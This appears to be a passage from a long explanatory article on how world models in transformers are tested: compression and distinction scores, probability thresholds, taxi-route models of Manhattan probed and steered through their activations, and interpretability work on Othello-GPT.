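The compression test uses two sequences that lead to the same state, such as LR and RL, which both lead to (1, 1). The true boundary is empty, so recall is undefined and any difference between the model's continuations is a mistake. A pair scores 1 if the model's boundary is empty and 0 otherwise, and the final score is an average over many states. The distinction test uses sequences that lead to different states and measures both precision and recall.

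Each test can detect a failure that the other misses. The uniform guesser allows the same continuations after every sequence, so it gets a perfect compression score but a distinction recall of 0. A model that treats every sequence as a separate state could find every real difference and still fail the compression test. One of the taxi models comes close to this, with nearly perfect distinction scores and a compression score of about a half. When Vafa and colleagues tested that model's compression using continuations only one move long, it scored 100%.

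Other researchers have used the compression test to evaluate new training methods, for instance in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025).

### How unlikely is illegal?

So far "allows" has meant "gives a probability above zero". This definition doesn't work for a real transformer, which would allow every sequence because its final layer gives every token some positive probability. The tests therefore count a token as allowed only if its probability exceeds a threshold, ε. Vafa and colleagues use ε = 0.01 for their main results.

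Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, had already applied a probability threshold, ε, to each token rather than to the whole sequence. The probability of a whole sequence shrinks with its length. If a taxi has two equally likely turns at each of fifty corners, any particular ride has a probability of about one in 10¹⁵, even though every turn is legal. Hewitt and colleagues also noted that a single network generates different languages depending on ε. They count a network as generating a language if *some* threshold yields exactly the right sequences, whereas the compression and distinction scores are computed for one threshold at a time.

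Suppose that a model of the three-corner town gives these probabilities after two rides to C:

| Next move | After "E, N" | After "NE" |
|---|---|---|
| S (legal) | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| SW (legal) | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| N (illegal) | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With ε = 0.1, the model allows SW after the first ride but not after the second, so it treats C as two corners. With ε = 0.025, it allows exactly the legal moves after both rides. With ε = 0.01, it also allows N after both, so it passes the compression test at this step even though it implies a street that doesn't exist.

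The same thing happens in real models. For the taxi model trained on random walks, lowering ε from 0.1 to one in a million raised the compression score from 0.16 to 0.99 but reduced distinction recall from 1.00 to 0.11. No threshold that Vafa and colleagues tried gave perfect scores on both tests, and neither did two alternative rules, which accept the k most probable tokens or the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p. The model's implied map was therefore incoherent under every rule they tried, but how incoherent it appeared depended on the threshold. At ε = 0.0001, the same model scored 0.79 on compression and 0.97 on distinction recall, which suggests a much more coherent map than the result at 0.01.

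A deeper problem is that a low probability may mean "illegal" or just "unlikely". Balogh and Jelasity point out that training on strong players' chess games doesn't teach a model to separate illegal moves from bad ones, since neither appears in the games. A perfect predictor of shortest routes would likewise give almost no probability to a legal turn in the wrong direction. By the definition of recovery, it would have failed to learn the street map despite making no errors on the task it was trained on. The definition works much better for data in which every legal move is reasonably common, such as random walks, than for data from experts.

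Balogh and Jelasity call the threshold ad hoc, and avoid it by searching for legal games after which the model's chosen move is illegal. Another option is to compare probabilities directly, and count two sequences as equivalent if the model's predictions after them always stay similar. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (2024) shows that this gives only a tolerance relation, which need not be transitive. If the probability of SW after three rides is 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, and we tolerate differences of up to 0.07, the second ride matches the first and the third, but the first and third don't match each other, so it is unclear how many corners the model has. A threshold avoids this problem because it gives each sequence a set of allowed continuations, and two sets are either identical or not.

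### Which sequences get tested

The definitions cover every sequence, so in practice a test has to use a sample. For the taxi models, a state is a pair of corners, the taxi's current location and its destination, because a ride may legally end only at the destination. With 4,580 corners, there are about 21 million states. Vafa and colleagues pick a state at random, choose a length, and take two random walks of that length backwards from the current location. This gives them two different routes to the same corner.

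The compression test takes two routes to the same place, generates 30 continuations from the model after one route, and checks every token after the other. A single token below the threshold fails the pair, so the test is severe for long continuations. Thirty continuations of 50 tokens contain 1,500 tokens, and if each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of falling below the threshold, the pair would pass only 22% of the time. Real failures probably cluster, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but a compression score of 0.5 doesn't mean that the model's predictions conflict between routes on about half of all moves.

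Thirty samples can miss a disagreement, so the reported score is an upper bound on the score a complete check would give.

The choice of routes also affects the score. Random backward walks resemble the rides in random-walk training data but look nothing like shortest routes, so a model trained on shortest routes gets unfamiliar input from the start of the test. Testing on such input is fair if the claim is that the model recovers the automaton, since recovery covers every legal sequence. But a low score does not show that the model is incoherent on the kind of rides it was trained on.

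For the distinction test, Vafa and colleagues approximate the true boundary in Manhattan by listing continuations of five moves, and they report similar results with longer continuations. This works where nearby differences in the street pattern are enough to tell two corners apart within a few moves. In cumulative Connect-4 with 1,000 rows, a search limited to five moves would usually find no boundary.

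Engineers who test software and circuits have studied a similar problem for decades. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) describes the best-known solution, the W-method, which generates a finite list of tests from a finite automaton. If a black box has no more states than the automaton and passes every test, it must behave identically to the automaton on every input. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) notes that testers usually have no sensible way to bound the number of states in a black box, and that with existing methods the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of extra states they allow for.

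Sampling can show that a model's implied world is inconsistent, but it can't prove that one is consistent, because a transformer can have an enormous number of internal configurations. Its route might match the street map for 80 turns and then stop matching it, and no test with shorter rides would reveal this.

### Worlds that are not finite automata

Both tests work only if the tester knows the true automaton and every continuation is either legal or illegal. Vafa and colleagues call this the main limitation, but they suspect that the ideas behind compression and distinction also apply to richer worlds.

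*The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) adapts the theorem to environments that an agent sees only partly. It merges situations that a limited agent cannot distinguish by more than a set tolerance, which reduced 257 states to between three and five in one standard planning problem. This theory is not yet a test for trained sequence models. Vafa and other colleagues later devised a different test, the inductive bias probe, for planetary orbits, where no step is "illegal".

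### Which part failed?

As with the reconstructed street map, a poor score could mean either that a model has a wrong map or that it loses track of its position on a correct one. The compression test is meant to detect whether a model treats two routes to the same corner as the same state. But a model could also fail on a pair of routes that it had compressed correctly, if it represented the same corner after both routes and then lost track of its position several turns into one of the continuations. Beckmann and colleagues raise this objection to the original interpretation of the taxi results.

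## Predicting taxi routes through Manhattan

The taxi models are a good test of this objection because two groups have studied the same networks by different methods. Vafa and colleagues examined the models' outputs in 2024, and Beckmann and colleagues examined the activations in a preprint from September 2026. Both groups find that the models sometimes produce impossible routes, but they explain the errors differently, at least for the most accurate of the three models.

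### Three sets of routes

New York's taxi regulator has published the pick-up and drop-off coordinates of rides in 2014. Vafa and colleagues used the Manhattan rides from January to March, about 3.4 million after removing duplicates. They matched each pick-up and drop-off to the nearest intersection on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, where a street runs from one intersection to the next. A typical intersection has two legal moves.

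The coordinates don't show how a taxi got from one end of its ride to the other, so the researchers generated the routes themselves, in three ways:

- Shortest paths: one route per trip, the shortest by distance. This gave 2.9 million routes and 120 million tokens.
- Noisy shortest paths: the researchers lengthened every street by a random amount, as traffic might, and found the shortest routes again. They did this for 50 different patterns of traffic, which gave 31 million routes and 1.7 billion tokens.
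- Random walks: these ignore the real trips. Each walk starts at a random corner and takes a random street at every corner, for a length fixed in advance between 3 and 100. There are 91 million of them, with 4.7 billion tokens.

Every sequence starts with a token for the origin and one for the destination, followed by the turns and a token that marks the end. For a random walk, the destination is the corner where the walk happened to stop. No origin-destination pair appears in both the training and the test data, so a model can't succeed by repeating a route it memorised for the same pair.

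The researchers trained two transformers on each set, one with 89 million parameters and one with 1.5 billion, and kept whichever predicted unseen routes better. This was the smaller model for shortest paths and the larger model for the other two sets.

### Good directions, poor scores

When given an unseen origin and destination and always taking its most probable turn, every model produced a valid route in 96% to 99% of cases. For the shortest-path model, 97% of the routes were the shortest possible. For the noisy version, 94% were the shortest under one of the traffic patterns in its training data. The models also scored well on the two older checks that Vafa and colleagues applied. The first two columns below give those results, which are how often the top-ranked turn is legal and how often a linear probe on the last layer identifies the current corner.

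| Training routes | Legal next turn | Corner found by probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| None (untrained network) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

(The first column rounds up; no model was perfect.)

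The shortest-path models do badly on both of the newer tests, perhaps partly because efficient routes leave out legal but wasteful turns. Lowering the threshold from 1% to one in a million should admit many of those turns, and it raises the shortest-path model's compression score to 0.70. But the model's distinction recall is still only 0.29, which means it misses most of the differences between corners.

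The random-walk model, by contrast, fails only on compression. Vafa and colleagues found that the shortest-path model had more compression failures at corners with more two-way streets.

### Drawing the map

To draw a model's implied map, Vafa and colleagues sampled 6,400 pairs of corners at random and had the model generate a route for each. Their algorithm starts with all the real corners in their real places and no streets. It then follows each route turn by turn, adding the real street whenever a turn is legal. If a turn is illegal, it has to add a false street, choosing the one that lets the route continue for as many turns as possible.

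The algorithm also limits each corner to one exit in each direction and four exits in total, and each street to half a mile. Some sets of routes can't satisfy these limits. For example, if two rides each make a single move east from the same corner but end in different places, no map can fit both. In the random-walk model's published map, the algorithm failed to fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes. When the researchers allowed eight exits per corner and streets of up to a mile, 1,323 routes still did not fit.

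Vafa and colleagues tested whether a few random errors in correct routes could make the map look as strange as the model's. They took correct routes and corrupted a fifth of them, the same share as the model's own invalid routes, by changing the direction of one randomly chosen turn in each. The map from these corrupted routes looked much more like Manhattan than the model's did, so the model's errors are not random slips in an otherwise correct list of turns.

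The control is less informative about a model that loses track of its location. Changing one turn in a correct route leaves all the later turns consistent with the real route, so the algorithm can usually repair the damage with a short false street to the next real corner. But if a model has an accurate map and generates moves for a corner several blocks away, its later turns may fit the streets around that other corner, and the algorithm would draw a long street to get there.

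### Detours

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the incoherence matters in use. While a model was generating a route, they overrode each of its turns with a fixed probability. In the random version they forced a randomly chosen legal turn, and in the adversarial version the legal turn that the model ranked lowest. A way to reach the destination within 100 moves always remained. The share of valid routes was as follows:

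| Training routes | Type of detour | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
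| Random walks | adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

Vafa told MIT that accuracy drops to 67% "if we close just 1 percent of the possible streets". This description is loose, because the test closed no streets and instead gave each turn a 1% chance of being replaced. The shortest-path routes average about 38 turns, so roughly a third of rides would include at least one replaced turn. About a third of rides failed, which suggests that a single replaced turn was usually enough to ruin a route.

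That is a striking weakness in a system that finds the true shortest path 97% of the time. The shortest-path model's training data contained no routes that recovered from a mistake, and the model seems to have learned very little about how to recover from one.

Detours barely affect the random-walk model until they make up half its turns or more. Vafa and colleagues point out that this fits its better test scores, although three models are too few to establish how closely the scores track robustness. The evidence for a coherent map is strongest for this model, so its errors most need explaining.

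### Inside the random-walk model

Beckmann and colleagues looked for a representation of Manhattan in the large random-walk model's activations. For each corner, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the average over all corners, which gave a direction in activation space for that corner. To locate the taxi on a new ride, they picked the corner whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18 of 48, this method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of corners.

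Beckmann and colleagues tested whether the model uses the position that the probe scores had suggested was readable. They chose pairs of corners, X and T, that were each one move from the same destination but needed different moves to reach it. They let the taxi arrive at X, then subtracted X's direction from the activations and added T's. If the model uses this position, its next move should be the one that leads from T to the destination. That happened in 93% of the 200 scenes on which they compared edits of different strengths. It never happened without the edit, and happened in 8% of scenes when they inserted the direction of a random corner instead. In a larger run, the edit worked in most scenes for 94% of the 4,202 corners they could test.

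To test whether the network also represents the streets, the researchers averaged its layer 31 activations for each corner, passed each average directly to the output layer, and counted moves with a probability above 1% as legal. This gave exactly the right set of legal moves for 99.4% of corners.

They used two tests to find where the streets lead. In the steering test, they inserted a corner's direction into an otherwise averaged prompt, fed the network one legal move, and measured which corner's direction grew most. The correct next corner ranked first for 76.6% of the 8,934 streets tested and in the top five for 93.3%. In the probing test, they trained a separate linear probe for each compass direction to predict the next corner from the network's activations during ordinary rides. At corners the probes had not been trained on, they predicted the correct next corner for 89.2% of legal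 moves, including moves the taxi did not make.

The steering result seems to me stronger than the probe result, since the network computes the next corner by itself. The probe could partly succeed even if the network stored no streets, because the corner directions also encode latitude and longitude quite precisely. It could shift the taxi's position north or east and choose a corner near the result. However, steering works much less well on other random-walk models.

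A separate mechanism, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, steers the taxi toward its destination. It is a two-dimensional plane in the model's activations, and the angle within this plane gives the bearing of the destination with a median error of about 18 degrees. When they set the angle by hand, the taxi travelled in the chosen direction. When they removed the plane, the taxi still kept to legal streets more than 99% of the time, but the share of rides that reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%.

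They also found a direction that controls how much the taxi wanders. The model had learned to imitate random walks, which take roundabout routes, so its rides averaged 3.7 times the length of the shortest path. Subtracting this direction reduced the average to 1.26 times, though slightly fewer rides reached their destination. This would be hard to explain if the network contained only statistics about which turn tends to follow which.

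This contradicts what many readers took from the original experiment. MIT reported that the model gave near-perfect directions "without having formed an accurate internal map of the city", but that now looks wrong for the random-walk model.

### How the model loses its place

If the map is good, the errors need another explanation. Beckmann and colleagues propose one based on superposition, in which a network represents more things than it has independent directions for. The activations at each layer are a list of 1,600 numbers, but the directions for some 4,500 corners lie mostly within a 244-dimensional part of that space, so they can't all be at right angles to each other. The average angle between a corner's direction and its nearest neighbour is 48 degrees, so when the network writes one corner strongly, it also writes the neighbour at about two-thirds of that strength.

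Overlap between corners is usually harmless because the true corner still has the strongest signal. It becomes a problem when that signal weakens while noise from unrelated activity stays the same. In one sample of routes, the signal was a little over 400 on the researchers' scale and the noise was about 50. With a signal of 400, overlap alone puts the nearest neighbour at about 268, so noise would have to add another 132 for it to overtake the true corner. If the signal falls to 170, the neighbour is only 56 behind, which is about the usual size of the noise. Even a corner with almost no overlap would then need only about three times the usual noise to overtake, and a few of the 4,500 candidates will probably get that much.

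Many of these mix-ups don't affect the route, because corners with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the corners into 104 groups by their legal moves and found that 91% of corners had a direction closest to their own group's average. They call this affordance packing. If the network confuses two corners whose legal moves are N and E, its next turn will still be legal.

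The network can then recover because it works out the taxi's position largely from its record of recent positions. On rides of about 30 moves, erasing all the past positions reduced the accuracy of locating the taxi from 99.8% to 14.8%, while keeping only the last six gave 91.7%. Erasing the record of past moves instead made almost no difference. So the network updates a running estimate of the taxi's position, and it often corrects a single bad estimate among several good ones.

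The signal is weakest late in a ride when the destination is still far away. This situation almost never arose in training, because random walks don't get far. The median training ride ended 9 moves from where it began, while the random pairs that Vafa and colleagues used for their maps are a median of 32 moves apart. States with at least 60 moves made and at least 20 still to go make up 0.1% of those on rides like the training ones and 5.4% of those on the map-making rides, but 57% of the illegal turns occurred in these states.

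Oddly, when the researchers changed only the destination token, from a nearby corner to a distant one, the network's signal for its current position weakened in 87% of cases. They suspect that the network learned to do this, but say the purpose is unclear.

On the map-making rides, the model reached its destination 81% of the time and made an illegal turn on 8.5% of rides. The rest stopped in the wrong place or ran out of moves. Beckmann and colleagues classified 1,681 illegal turns by the state of the activations just before them, and then tested the explanation by clearing the noise while leaving the true corner's signal in place:

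| Failure | Activations just before the illegal turn | Share of illegal turns | Illegal-turn probability removed by clearing noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full corruption | an almost unrelated corner is strongest | 29% | 63% |
| Fatal slip | a partly overlapping corner is strongest | 25% | 80% |
| Silent slip | the true corner is strongest, but others still promote illegal turns | 24% | 90% |
| Give-up slip | a signal to stop is active far from the goal, and noise is high | 16% | 74% |

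Most of the remaining 6% were turns to which the model gave a tiny probability and which the random sampling happened to select.

Clearing the noise requires information about the true corner that the model doesn't have, so the network could not make this repair itself. But the repair does show that the fault is in the model's representation of position rather than its stored facts about streets. If those facts were wrong, cleaning up the position would not make most of the illegal turns disappear.

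Detours disrupt the random-walk model in the same way. At the 75% setting, a forced turn weakened the position signal no more than one of the model's own turns did. But each forced turn was the lowest-ranked legal one, which nearly always leads away from the goal, so after 60 moves the taxi was still about 30 moves from its destination. Taxis in the training routes were rarely that far away after so many moves. Full corruption accounted for about half of the illegal turns.

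### Same corner, different continuations

Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test, of which 94 failed. In every pair, including all the failures, the activations at the end of both routes identified the same, correct corner.

In the test, the model generates whole continuations up to the destination, and the destinations are drawn from all over Manhattan. In 83 of the 146 pairs, the destination was more than 40 moves away. The model tends to lose track of the taxi's location later in these long continuations, after many moves, when it may still be far from the destination.

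To check this, the researchers took 60 pairs of twelve-move routes and changed only the destination token. If the problem lay in recognising the corner, moving the goal shouldn't matter much. In fact, it made almost all the difference:

| Distance to the goal (moves) | Illegal turns per 1,000 | Compression score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| 5–11 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 12–20 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| 21–30 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
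| 31–45 | 1.18 | 0.70 |
| 46–60 | 4.45 | 0.40 |
| 61–99 | 9.18 | 0.17 |

The model passes the compression test almost perfectly at distances that were common in training. Its score of 0.50 mostly reflects goals much farther away than those in its training data.

Still, the compression failures are real. The two routes in a pair have the same length and the same goal, and the test appends identical continuations to both. If the model allows a turn after one route but not the other, the routes must have produced different activations, such as a slightly weaker position signal or a different record of earlier corners. The new evidence does rule out the natural interpretation of the score, that the network represents one corner as two.

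### How much of the original result survives

The preprint is recent and seems to have drawn no published reply. In my view, its main claim about the random-walk model is well supported, because the edits changed the model's behaviour as predicted and were compared with random edits. The evidence that losing the position explains the bad scores is less complete.

In the best test of this explanation, researchers added the correct corner's direction to the activations after every move. The share of map-making rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, which removes about two-thirds of the illegal rides. Success on the hardest detour test rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score only from 0.524 to 0.691, so the model still failed the compression test on almost a third of pairs. The edit strengthened the signal at one layer but did not remove the noise, so some confusion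 between corners would have remained. Other causes may also contribute, and measuring the compression score with the noise removed throughout would help to separate their effect from that of the noise.

Another random-walk model in the same preprint gives further reason to doubt that compression mainly measures how often a model loses track of its location. This model is smaller and was trained for six passes through the data instead of one. It identifies the wrong corner on 0.56% of steps, compared with 1.52% for the large model, and it also makes fewer illegal turns and handles detours better. If compression mainly measured lost location, the smaller model should do clearly better on it, but its score of 0.523 is practically identical to the large model's. A version of the smaller model from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained with an additional objective,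 identifies the wrong corner even less often and scores 0.556.

These smaller models also complicate the evidence about streets. In the steering test, the correct next corner ranks among the top five for 93.5% of streets in the large model but only 39.7% in the small one, although the street probe works well on both. Beckmann and colleagues prefer the probe as a general indicator, and suggest that the steering test's artificial prompt works poorly for some networks. They may be right, but outside the one model they studied in depth, their argument then relies more on the probe, which is the weaker kind of evidence.

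The largest limitation is that the defence covers only random walks. The same measurements give very different results for the other two training sets:

| Measurement | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners located at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Corners where editing the position usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Streets found by the probe | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
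| Corners with exactly the right legal moves | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Error when steering by the goal compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Success on the hardest detour test | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The models trained on efficient routes have a usable representation of the direction to their destination, so they can head roughly the right way without an accurate map of intersections and streets. This may explain why they produce such good routes but still fail after one wrong turn.

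The original probe located the taxi 91% of the time in the same shortest-path model. The 12.7% figure is much lower partly because it counts only the corners that pass a high bar, and partly because it comes from a simpler method, averaging activations. In a side experiment on this model, a trained probe located the taxi 92.3% of the time and the averages only 53.9%. But editing the activations along the probe's directions moved the taxi in only 20.5% of scenes, and editing with the averages moved it in only 35.5%. So the shortest-path model's activations contain the current corner in a form that a probe can extract but that, as far as these edits can detect, has limited influence on the next turn.

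Model size and amount of training can't easily explain why the noisy shortest-path model has a worse map than the large random-walk model. The two have the same architecture, and the shortest-path model processed more tokens in training, 8.4 billion against 4.7 billion, because it went through its smaller data set five times. It had fewer distinct routes to learn from, but the kind of routes is the more likely reason for its poor map. Efficient routes to a known destination rarely show what happens when a taxi goes the wrong way, so a model can predict them almost as well without learning this.

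Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found a similar contrast on much smaller maps. They trained transformers on a million four-by-four grids and renamed the nodes in every sequence, so a network had to work out each map from the walk in its prompt. One network learned to continue random walks. Another read a walk that visited every node once and then had to produce the shortest path between two of them.

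The researchers erased the activations for all past compass directions at each layer in turn. On loops of 4 to 12 moves, the random-walk network failed when they did this in the early layers but was fully accurate when they did it at layer 8 or later. By that point it had stored its position in a form that no longer depended on the list of moves. The shortest-path network depended on the list through all 12 layers. Further training with random walks in the prompt made it handle unfamiliar walks much better but did not remove this dependence.

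The Manhattan comparison is better controlled than the one in the grid study because all three taxi models had the same task, predicting the next token of a route. In the grid study, the shortest-path networks were not trained to predict the walk itself, so they differed from the random-walk network in task as well as data. Of the taxi models, only the random-walk model acquired a map that it has been shown to use.

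## Board games: Othello and chess

Researchers have trained Othello and chess networks on random games as well as on games between real players, so the two games are a good test of whether the kind of training data matters as much elsewhere as it did for the taxi models. Researchers have also analyzed one Othello network in enough detail to see how it computes part of the board state.

### Othello-GPT

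Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the middle. Each new disc has to trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The record of a game lists only the squares played, such as C4. To tell from this record which moves are legal, a reader has to work out the colour of every disc, and a single move can change the colour of several.

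In 2023 Kenneth Li and co-workers trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in such records. One version learned from about 140,000 games between people, usually called the championship games, and another from millions of synthetic games made of random legal moves. Neither version received a picture of the board. The researchers then trained 64 probes, one small two-layer network per square, to read from the activations whether the square was black, white or empty. The probes got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with 26.2% for probes of an untrained transformer, as Yuan and Søgaard (2025) recount in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. Linear probes did little better than chance. The team also edited the activations so that the probes indicated a different board, and the network's predictions shifted to moves legal on that board.

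Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that linear probes work after all if they classify each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. The error rate fell below 10%.

The choice of labels affects what a linear probe can find. Suppose that for each disc the network stores a number m, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". It also stores a number p, which is +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black when m × p = 1. A linear probe can add m and p but can't multiply them, so it can't read off the colour even though the network has all the information.

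Linear directions also make edits simple. In the post *Actually Othello GPT has a linear emergent world*, Nanda takes the activations' coordinate along the "mine versus theirs" direction for one square and sets it to −X times its original value. If z is the list of activations and d is a direction of length 1, the edit is

z′ = z − (1 + X)(z · d)d.

With X = 1, a coordinate of 3 becomes −3, and the disc changes owner. The network then gives probability to moves that this change makes legal, though noticeably less than to moves that were already legal. The original edits are good evidence that the network uses its internal board, but they changed the colour of only one disc at a time, so they don't show that it would work with any board one could write into it.

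### A rule for one column

The edits don't show how the network computes the state of the board from a list of moves. In 2024, four researchers in a training programme run by Nanda studied this in the version trained on random games. They concluded in an interim report that the network probably applies many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board.

Telling which squares are empty is easy, because a square is occupied once its name has appeared in the list of moves. One of the team's working notes, *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, traces this computation to the first layer, where attention heads pass information about earlier moves to the current one.

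Ownership is harder. A second note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, follows a single neuron in the second layer. It concerns A4, a square on the top edge, and the three squares below it, B4, C4 and D4. The neuron carries out this rule:

If A4 has just been played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

The label is "theirs" because the player who has just moved is the opponent of the player about to move. The mechanism has three steps:

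1. A first-layer neuron fires when A4 has just been played, which pushes the rule neuron to fire.
2. Another first-layer neuron fires if B4 is still empty, and this holds the rule neuron back. If B4 appears earlier in the game, three attention heads carry a signal that switches the second neuron off. (The note doesn't trace the corresponding check on C4.)
3. When the rule neuron fires, it adds "theirs" to the activations for all three squares.

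The rule is plausible because a disc on A4 often captures the discs below it. But it may capture discs along the top row or a diagonal instead, and then the discs below keep their owner. In the 50 games the note examines, the rule neuron fired in all but the six where B4 or C4 was empty. In seven of the 44 games where it fired, B4 or C4 belonged to the player about to move, so the rule was wrong about one time in six. In most of those seven games, the network's record of the square was wrong or undecided for the first few layers, but later layers corrected it, and by the fifth of the eight layers it was right in all seven.

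No rule decides a square by itself. In the example the note traces most closely, this rule accounts for 20–25% of the shift that took C4 from undecided to "theirs". Two other neurons in the same layer pushed the same column in the same direction.

The team found similar specialisation in the second half of the job, working out the legal moves from the board. There are 1,036 arrangements of discs in a line that make some move legal. The team looked for neurons that fire when any of a small set of these arrangements is present, and scored them by F1, which is 1 if a neuron never misses an arrangement and never fires without one. On 60,000 boards, 610 neurons scored above 0.99. Switching off such neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the matching move by an average of only 1.5%, so the network doesn't depend heavily on any one of them. Switching them off in the last layer raised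 the probability by 15% on average. The team suspects that these last neurons even out the probabilities, since all legal moves are equally likely in random games.

Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves have been played. This helps predict legal moves because corner squares are never legal in the first few moves and are more likely to be legal later.

A bag of rules like this could also explain why the network's top choice is still illegal in about 1 in 10,000 positions, because the rules may occasionally add up to the wrong answer on an unusual board. But the team had not examined those errors, and it says it can't rule out a single compact algorithm operating alongside the rules.

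### Objections to the bag of heuristics

*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a post based on a bachelor's thesis, reports a test that went against the team's theory. The author defined many precise rules, each of which applies when a certain number of discs have to change owner in a certain direction, and used 10,000 games to list the neurons that were more active when each rule applied. Then, for each move, the author replaced every neuron's output with its average, except for the neurons listed under the rules that applied. If those neurons were responsible for changing the discs' owner, the right discs should still have changed owner.

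The results were no better than when the author replaced the output of every neuron, except in later layers, where the procedure left many neurons untouched. The author calls this "mild evidence" against the theory, but notes that the test covered only one type of rule and that the code may have contained a bug.

The result is less damaging than it first appears because the thesis tested a different type of rule from the A4 rule. The thesis looked for neurons that detect actual captures, whereas the A4 neuron fires whenever a capture is likely and other neurons correct its mistakes. Removing those other neurons would leave the mistakes uncorrected. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that each neuron handles its own captures, but many imprecise, overlapping rules could have produced the same failure.

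Readers of the interim report also objected that making many provisional guesses in parallel and correcting them later may be close to the best method available to a transformer. The network can't update the board one move at a time through a whole game, because a layer can only use what lower layers have already computed for earlier moves. If the network finishes the board for move 19 in layer 6, its first layers can't use that board when they process move 20. Eight layers are too few to apply up to 60 moves one after another.

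Another reader pointed out that any algorithm looks like a mass of unrelated local checks when a circuit carries it out in parallel. The "bag" would be one general procedure written out many times if a short description generated all the rules, for example if the A4 rule had a counterpart for every square on the edge. The team had traced too few rules to tell.

Either way, the heuristics in this network compute a board, and the edits show that later layers use it.

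### Coherent and incoherent Othello

Vafa and colleagues ran the compression and distinction tests on both of the original Othello networks:

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on synthetic games, which is nearly perfect here, appears to be the one whose internals the 2024 team examined. A network can therefore compute the state with many fallible rules and still imply an almost entirely coherent world, so a coherent implied world is not evidence of one general procedure.

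This network also does much better than the random-walk taxi model, which scored 0.50 on compression. One likely reason is that the Othello test resembles training more closely than the taxi test, which used distant destinations. For Othello, Vafa and colleagues simulated 1,000 random games and picked boards that had appeared in at least two games. Random games diverge quickly, so most of these boards probably come from the opening. The score is therefore weak evidence of whether the network recognises the same late-game board after two very different games.

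The same choice of boards puts the championship network at a disadvantage, since people don't open games at random. The 1% threshold makes this worse by excluding legal moves that good players avoid. The detour test doesn't use a threshold, and the gap there is just as large. These are the shares of games that stayed legal at each rate of replaced moves:

| Training games | Replacement | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% |
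|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | random | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Championship | lowest-ranked | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Synthetic | random | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Synthetic | lowest-ranked | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

A game of Othello lasts about 60 moves, so if 1% of moves are replaced, about 45% of games would contain at least one replaced move. About a third of the championship network's games failed, so a single unexpected move seems to have been enough to make the network fail in roughly three quarters of the games that contained one.

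The two Othello data sets differ in size as well as in the kind of game. According to Yuan and Søgaard, the championship set has 132,588 games and the synthetic set has 23.8 million, about 180 times as many. Expert play may explain the difference in results, as with the taxi model trained on shortest paths, but this comparison can't separate its effect from that of the number of games.

Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, on subsets of both the championship and the synthetic games. With 20,000 games of each kind, a GPT-2 trained from scratch chose an illegal move 17.7% of the time on unseen championship games and 26.8% of the time on unseen synthetic ones. So for the same amount of data, human games are easier to continue legally, presumably because players concentrate on a few good moves. With all the data, the order reversed, and the error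 rate was 5.6% on championship games and less than 0.1% on synthetic ones. A model can therefore reach high accuracy on expert games with less knowledge of the rules than it would need on synthetic games.

When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates increased sharply. For those trained from scratch on all the synthetic games, the rate rose from below 0.1% to between 2.8% and 5.5%. If each move independently had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, at least one of the two would be wrong only about 0.2% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard see the increase as a sign that the models struggle to plan ahead, but playing two legal moves requires no strategy, so the cause remains unclear.

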